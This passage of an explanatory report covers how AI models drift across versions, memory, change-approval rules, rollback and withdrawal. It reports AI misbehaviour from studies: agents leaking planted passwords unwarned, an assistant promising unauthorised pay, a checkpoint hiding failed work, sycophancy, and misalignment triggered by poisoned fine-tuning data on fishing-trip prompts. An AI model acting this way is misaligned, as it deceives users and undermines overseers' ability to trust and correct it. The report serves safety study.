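This didn't explain why other users saw goblins too. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The habit had spread to the rest of the model's behaviour, even though only Nerdy replies had earned the reward.

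The habit could then return through the training data. Developers often train a model on replies that earlier models wrote. If some of the highly rewarded replies mention goblins, the next round of training makes the word more common, and it appears even more often in the next set of replies. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

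OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The instruction excepted creatures that were clearly relevant.

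This case gives some support to the claim that drift can be corrected, since OpenAI found the cause and removed it. But OpenAI did not retire the personality until about four months after the first clear sign, and the successor still inherited the habit. The word "goblin" is also about the easiest fault to trace, because a program can search billions of words for it. If the reward had favoured slightly overconfident answers, OpenAI couldn't have found them in the training data by searching for a word.

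Developers could catch some verbal habits earlier by comparing each version's word frequencies with those of an anchor version, then reading examples of the words that have increased most. They wouldn't need to predict which words to check, such as "goblin". But this method won't reveal habits that don't depend on particular words.

### Memory as a version nobody tested

The release pipeline starts when a programmer submits an edit or a training run produces a checkpoint. It doesn't start when an assistant saves a note about a user, so that change goes through no regression tests or canary release. If a million people use an assistant with memory, there are soon a million slightly different systems, and the developer has usually tested only the version with an empty memory. Cursor is also considering versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would create more sets of weights,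 though these could still go through the regression suite.

Several studies from 2026 measured how stored notes change behaviour. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues studied assistants that accumulate only ordinary, harmless material. In one example, an assistant reads that one employee will get £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. Its memory combines these figures into a range for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000, which nobody has authorised.

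A simple count of such mistakes over time would have been misleading. The team ran an email assistant on the real mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations increased over the months, but they also increased for an assistant with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive.

To isolate the effect of memory, the team saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests. A response counted as a violation only if it was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and contained unsafe material that the team could trace to the stored notes. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, memory systems that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of 30 to 50 percent, while a system that mostly used recent material stayed at around 10 to 20 percent. Violation rates still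 rose when the team shuffled the order of the interactions, so the increase came mainly from what was in memory.

The team chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates don't show how often such mistakes happen in real use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

The team also tested two agents that run on a user's own computer, OpenClaw and SecLaw, with four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They planted fake passwords in the files and gave the agents 20 ordinary programming tasks. The agents could read the passwords but were not supposed to reveal them. As the agents' memory filled with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated work notes, leaks became more common in all seven combinations of agent and model tested. GPT-5.4's leak rate levelled off at 10 percent of tasks on OpenClaw but reached 30 percent on SecLaw. No agent warned that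 it was doing something unsafe. With only 20 tasks, each leak adds 5 percentage points, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Stored preferences can also affect tasks where they don't belong. Someone who likes cheap flights, for example, probably doesn't want the cheapest backup of their company's data. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes about a user's impatience, thrift or taste for risk changed the settings an agent chose when using a tool. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, the agents chose worse settings in 38 to 83 percent of cases with such notes, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral ones. The team had refined the scenarios to bring out the problem. Two of its members also worked on the study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, so the two results are not fully independent. There is less evidence from commercial products.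 After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

Developers can include memory in release testing by running the regression suite with a range of memories as well as an empty one. With 1,000 test items and 50 sample users, each with notes from four dates, a full run takes 200,000 replies. A large company can afford this, at least for major releases. The sample memories must come from consenting users or a simulation, and either source may leave out the unusual users whose notes cause the most trouble.

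A developer can also check memory while the system is running. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks at the request and the assistant's retrieved notes before the assistant writes anything. It caught 97 to 98 percent of the violations, but judging by its combined scores, roughly half or more of its warnings were false alarms. That may be acceptable if a warning only makes the assistant answer without its notes.

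*DriftGuard* (2026) offers a way to find which stored note led an agent to do something wrong. It neutralises a note, runs the agent again from the same point, and compares the agent's next action and the outcome of the task with the original run. If the violation disappears, the note helped to cause it. Testing every note separately would be slow for a user with thousands of them, because each test needs a new run. It could also miss two notes that each cause the same violation, because neutralising one would leave the other in effect.

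### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have to decide whether an approval still holds after a product changes. If every update needed a new approval, manufacturers could hardly use systems that keep learning. The United States and the European Union let manufacturers describe certain changes in advance and make them later without a new approval.

For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a description a predetermined change control plan. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should include a description of the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application, though some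 other changes still require one.

ContaCT, for example, is a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. Feng and colleagues report that it correctly identified 87 percent of scans with a blockage and 89 percent of those without. Under a hypothetical plan, its maker could retrain it on more scans as long as neither figure fell. Adding patients' health records as a new kind of input might need a new application.

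The FDA's current advice, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, is final guidance from August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties.

When Feng and colleagues ran their simulations, the FDA had proposed the general idea but hadn't specified how to decide whether an update was acceptable. A manufacturer that followed its plan exactly could still cause bio-creep if the plan compared each update only with the one before it.

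The EU's version is in Article 43(4) of its AI Act. A high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets a job, has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements, and needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the first assessment also has to cover those changes.

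This rule is law, but companies don't have to comply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the Act and the EU's medical device rules apply together when a device keeps learning.

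Neither set of rules is meant for a product like Composer, since a general coding assistant is not a medical device and would not normally count as high-risk. The approach works best when the manufacturer can say in advance what will change. OpenAI could have written a plan to train a playful personality, but the plan would not have listed goblins as an expected effect. A plan can cover some unexpected changes by limiting results, such as how far the refusal rate may fall below that of the approved version.

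Memory is harder to include because a system's notes about each user depend on what that user does. The manufacturer of a medical assistant couldn't list the notes in advance, but it could specify what kinds of information the assistant may store, how long it keeps that information and which decisions the information may affect.

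## Rollback: what going back to an earlier version restores

When a release goes wrong, the quickest fix is usually to put the old version back. This worked in the online shop, where people in Hong Kong could order again within minutes of the rollback. The eighth assumption behind the software methods is that restoring the old version always restores the old behaviour. That assumption sometimes fails even for ordinary programs, and an AI system has more parts that a rollback doesn't restore.

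### How a team rolls back a program

1. **Keep the old build.** The release software stores the previous program together with its settings, ready to start again.
2. **Divert traffic.** It sends new requests to machines that run the old version. It also halts the staged rollout, which would otherwise go on installing the faulty one.
3. **Confirm recovery.** The team checks that failed orders fall back to 1 percent. If they don't, either the release wasn't the cause or it has left something behind.
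4. **Find the cause.** The programmer can now study the fault without customers losing orders in the meantime.

The team could instead leave the new version running while someone writes a fix. With every customer on the new version, the shop would lose 400 orders a day, or about 17 an hour. It would lose about three orders during a ten-minute rollback, compared with 50 during a three-hour fix. Google warns that patching a program during an outage will almost certainly prolong the harm to users.

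Waiting for a fix can still be better than rolling back. AWS suggests that a team may wait for a corrected release if the fault seems limited to one environment, such as a single data centre. Otherwise, the team should consider rolling back other environments too, even if they show no symptoms yet. Rolling back will also reopen any security hole that the faulty release closed.

Software can start a rollback automatically for easily counted faults like the shop's, but people have to decide whether to roll back if the old version has serious faults of its own or if going back would destroy something users have since created.

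### Data and overloads that outlast a release

Suppose the shop's new version also stored addresses in a new format. After a night of orders, the database would contain thousands of addresses that the old program couldn't read, so a rollback would add a second fault. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common reason its teams can't roll back is a change like this in how programs store data or exchange messages.

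The change can be tiny. In one of AWS's examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are working, and a programmer changes the interval to ten. During the release, servers still on the old version receive no signal for more than five seconds, treat the updated servers as failed and cut the connection.

AWS avoids such problems by splitting the change into two releases. The shop would first release a version that can read both address formats but still writes the old one. A few days later it would release a version that writes the new format. If the second release fails, the team can go back to the first, which reads both formats. The team can't go back to the original program after the second release, so AWS waits between the two until it is confident that it won't need to. Its engineers also rehearse the rollback. They install the new version on half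 of a test system, then on all of it, then put the old version back, and look for errors at each stage.

An overload can also persist after a rollback. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for when a system stays broken after the original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a website whose database can answer 300 requests a second. A cache handles 90 percent of requests, so the website can serve 3,000 a second.

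If a faulty release empties the cache, all 3,000 requests go to the database. Most of them time out, and users' devices send them again, which adds to the load. The team rolls back the release, but the cache is still empty and can't refill because the database is too busy to complete many requests. The team has to turn most users away until the system recovers.

Huang and colleagues found 21 failures that showed or plausibly fitted this pattern in public incident reports. Repeated requests sustained more than half of them. Engineers rolled back a configuration in only three, and each time they also took other measures. Brooker (2021) notes that similar problems are well known outside computing, for example in health care and control systems.

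An AI system with memory could fail in the same way. A faulty checkpoint might write a note advising coding agents to skip slow tests. After a rollback, the restored checkpoint might read the note, follow it and write more like it. The problem would then continue even though the developer had removed the version that started it.

### What stays changed in an AI system

| Part of the system | Can the developer keep an exact copy? | What can stay changed after a rollback |
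|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Nothing in the weights themselves |
| Harness | Yes, except for outside services | Websites and other services that the tools use |
| Memory | Yes, but restoring it erases newer notes | Notes that the faulty version wrote |
| Training data | Yes | Later models that learned from the faulty version's output |
| Users' habits | No | What people expect, and how far they trust the system |
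| Actions in the world | No, only a record of them | Sent messages, payments, published code |

**Weights** are the easiest part to restore, because a checkpoint is a file that can be copied exactly. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes. At that size, the roughly 1,700 checkpoints that Cursor could produce in a year would take up 3.4 petabytes, which a large company can afford to store. But restoring the weights doesn't repair the software that runs them, so it would not have fixed the infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

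**The harness** is mostly text and code, so the developer can also copy it exactly. The developer should restore the harness and the weights together, because an old checkpoint with a new system prompt may have to use tools it never saw in training, and nobody will have tested the combination.

**Memory** is harder to roll back. If a developer restores Monday's notes on Friday, the assistant forgets that a user mentioned a penicillin allergy on Wednesday. It may also bring back notes that the user has since deleted. The developer can avoid this by labelling each note with the version that wrote it, much as AWS recommends storing a version number with data. After a rollback, the developer can then set aside and check only the faulty version's notes. This still misses notes that a good version later wrote based on a faulty note. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback describes restoring the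 earlier model but doesn't mention checking the memories that ChatGPT had saved in the meantime.

A developer could test all this in advance with a rehearsal like AWS's. The developer would run the new version with simulated users for a while so that it builds up memories, then restore the old version and compare its behaviour with and without those memories.

**Training data** is a problem when developers train later models on replies from the faulty version, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. The developer can delete those replies if it has labelled them, but removing most of them may not be enough. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers. Their tests showed misalignment only once 25 percent of the health answers, or 75 percent of the code answers, were bad. But at 5 percent, an internal feature that the team linked to toxic characters was already clearly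 more active.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how a misaligned model can pass its tests. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 percent of the time when the trip was a fishing trip.

Rolling back a model does not undo its effects on users. Someone who spent a month with a flattering chatbot may have quit a job on its advice, or may now find an honest one cold.

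The faulty version's **actions** also remain after a rollback. A company can remove a bad edit from its own code, but it can't unsend an email. Even reversible actions can take a long time to find. If a faulty coding agent made 10,000 edits before the rollback and 1 percent of them contain a security hole, somebody has to find those 100. Reading all 10,000 at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. A record of which version made each edit at least limits the search to those 10,000.

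### A fault that entered 20 checkpoints ago

Suppose a company releases a new checkpoint of its coding model every five hours. Checkpoint 100 is live when a new test shows that the model has become more likely to hide failed work from users. The company tests older checkpoints and finds that the problem began with checkpoint 81. The model's score on coding tasks has risen from 78 at checkpoint 80 to 84 at checkpoint 100.

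| Remedy | Time needed | Coding score | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to checkpoint 80 | Minutes or hours | 78 | Loses 20 checkpoints of useful learning |
| Retrain from checkpoint 80 without the bad data | Days | Perhaps 84 | Computing costs, and someone has to identify the bad data |
| Train checkpoint 100 further on good examples | Hours | About 84 | The fault may survive where nobody tests for it |
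| Patch the system prompt | Minutes | About 84 | The weights don't change, and the patch may affect other behaviour |

Before giving up all 20 checkpoints, the company should measure how serious the fault was in each. It may have been barely present until checkpoint 93, in which case going back to 92 would keep much of the improvement. Schreiber and Goldstein could often find such a checkpoint in their insecure-code experiments. They recommend testing alignment on intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model, and want companies that sell fine-tuning to give customers access to these checkpoints.

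Retraining is the most thorough way to keep what the model learned without the fault, but it isn't simple. The company must have saved the training software's internal records along with the weights, or training won't resume exactly where it left off. With live training, users' reactions since checkpoint 81 were to a faulty model, so even the harmless data comes from conversations that a healthy model might not have had. The retrained model will also be a new model, so it has to go through the whole release process.

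If nobody can identify the bad data, the company can train with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, this removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the performance on the task. It would help with a similar fault but not fully correct it.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) also tests whether restricting selected internal features during fine-tuning can prevent the model from changing in ways that researchers associate with misalignment. The method worked well for one pass through the training data, but the misalignment returned when training continued. Freezing all the later layers didn't stop this, so the misalignment apparently returned through changes in the layers that weren't frozen.

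A prompt patch is useful mainly because it is fast. The company could patch the prompt first, then serve an earlier checkpoint while it retrains, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. For a harmless habit, such as mentioning goblins, the patch may be enough until the next model. Hiding failed work is more serious because users can't correct for failures they don't see, so removing it quickly is worth losing six points on coding tasks.

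### Whether repair by further training lasts

Further training would be the most attractive remedy if it worked reliably, since it takes little compute and keeps what the model has learned. The best early evidence came from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it on secure code instead. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 in total, although the paper reports 120), only 0.1 percent of its answers on their main test, a single ambiguous case, counted as misaligned.

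Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model trained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original subject may undo the bad training, while examples from another subject mainly stop it from affecting other behaviour. They caution that the result doesn't show that light training can remove every kind of misalignment.

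Later results are less encouraging. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, using up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat to repair the model. The repaired GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, a format resembling the insecure-code training, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers.

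The repair had still removed most of the problem, leaving only 0.41 percent of answers misaligned on an unusual prompt. But text that looks like code is normal in a coding product, and a million such requests a day would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers at that rate. The team used general chat for the repair, so training on secure code might have worked better. Either way, after a repair, a developer should test the model on prompts that resemble the data that caused the fault.

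Rao and colleagues' rapid repair mostly disappeared once they matched the lengths of good and bad answers. Their work also shows that the choice of test matters. They found little sign of the misalignment when they tried a well-known set of harmful requests, but their model gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Even before any repair, it could therefore have passed a test that checks only whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

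Further training can also make a model less useful. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares several ways to make models unsafe and then safe again. Retraining often restored safety only partially and slightly reduced the models' usefulness. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, generally restored safety best but also reduced usefulness.

Further training is a good way to reduce a fault while the developer prepares a better fix. It is harder to be sure that further training has removed the fault entirely, especially when the developer measures success with the same test that guided the repair. Restoring a checkpoint from before the bad training avoids this uncertainty, because those weights never had the fault.

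### What makes a version known to be good

The version engineers often call "last known good" is, in practice, one that passed the tests of its time and hasn't since drawn enough complaints to lose that label. Those tests can't have included the one that later exposed the fault, because that test would have caught the faulty version before release.

For example, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. It had never passed a release test for sycophancy because there wasn't one.

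Before choosing which old version to restore, the developer can turn the newly discovered fault into a test and run it on several of them. A version that passes may still show the fault occasionally. As in a canary release, 1,000 replies without the fault rule out only rates above about 0.3 percent.

The version also has to pass every test the developer has added since its release, because it may have faults that later versions corrected. An old model may be easy to trick with prompts that attackers have since published. It may also refuse dangerous requests more often than the current one but invent facts more often, so the developer has to decide which fault is worse. If no old version is good enough, the developer has to repair the current one, limit what it can do, or switch it off.

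Long use provides evidence that no test suite can replace, provided that someone measured the right things during that time. A version with six months of graded conversations is safer to restore than one that was live for five hours. Companies that release many checkpoints could therefore choose one every month or so, test it much more thoroughly and keep it ready as a fallback.

### Users who want to keep a version

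A rollback, like an upgrade, takes a version away from people, and they may object even when the developer thinks the replacement is better. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers.

The users' protest doesn't show whether GPT-4o was good for them. In experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer chatbots that flatter them. Some users also had practical reasons to object, since a new model can break prompts and workflows that took months to develop. A developer can't distinguish these reasons by counting complaints, so it needs to know what people were using the old version for.

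Resistance to rollback probably grows the longer a version stays in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, point out that neither had existed long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that developers will be less willing to withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies have built into their systems.

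Slow drift is harder to correct by rollback than a sudden fault. After a bad update, most users remember the earlier version and many are glad to have it back. If a chatbot has become a little warmer every week for a year, going back will feel like a sudden loss, and many newer users will never have used the earlier version. The developer can soften the change by announcing it in advance and offering both versions for a limited time, unless the version being withdrawn is dangerous.

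### Plans for limiting or withdrawing a model

O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote one of the early plans for what a company should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They list five kinds of measure:

- restrict who can use the model;
- limit how often people can use it;
- remove capabilities, such as access to tools or a long context;
- forbid particular uses;
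- shut the model down.

In one example of rollback as a fallback, a company finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and gives everyone else the previous generation until it has solved the problem. If the company doesn't know whether the previous generation is safe, the plan allows it to withdraw that one too.

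Before anything goes wrong, the company decides what evidence will trigger each measure and who may order it. It also agrees with important customers on what they will use if a model is withdrawn, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Without such an agreement, withdrawing a model could endanger people.

O'Brien and colleagues want both automatic and human triggers. A filter has to block instructions for a pathogen automatically, because a person would step in only after the user had them. But no list of triggers will cover every danger, so people must also be able to act when no limit has been crossed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sharing this power widely and cite Toyota's factories, where any line worker can pull a cord to stop production. A similar rule at OpenAI would have given more weight to the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

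The promises companies have made after their own incidents, such as OpenAI's wider grounds for blocking a launch and Anthropic's broader evals, mostly concern what happens before or during a release. They don't set a rate of misbehaviour at which the company would withdraw a live model. OpenAI has still used several measures from the list, including pausing its long-running internal model and limiting Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to selected testers. But a company that decides case by case has to weigh the danger against the loss of customers while an incident is under way, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that competitors may gain from its caution.

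All these measures require the developer to control access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues leave out models with openly released weights because most of the restrictions couldn't be enforced. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them, change them and keep running them. The developer can publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it can't make anyone switch. Stolen or leaked weights can't be recalled either, so O'Brien and colleagues also ask developers to be careful about which partner companies hold a copy.
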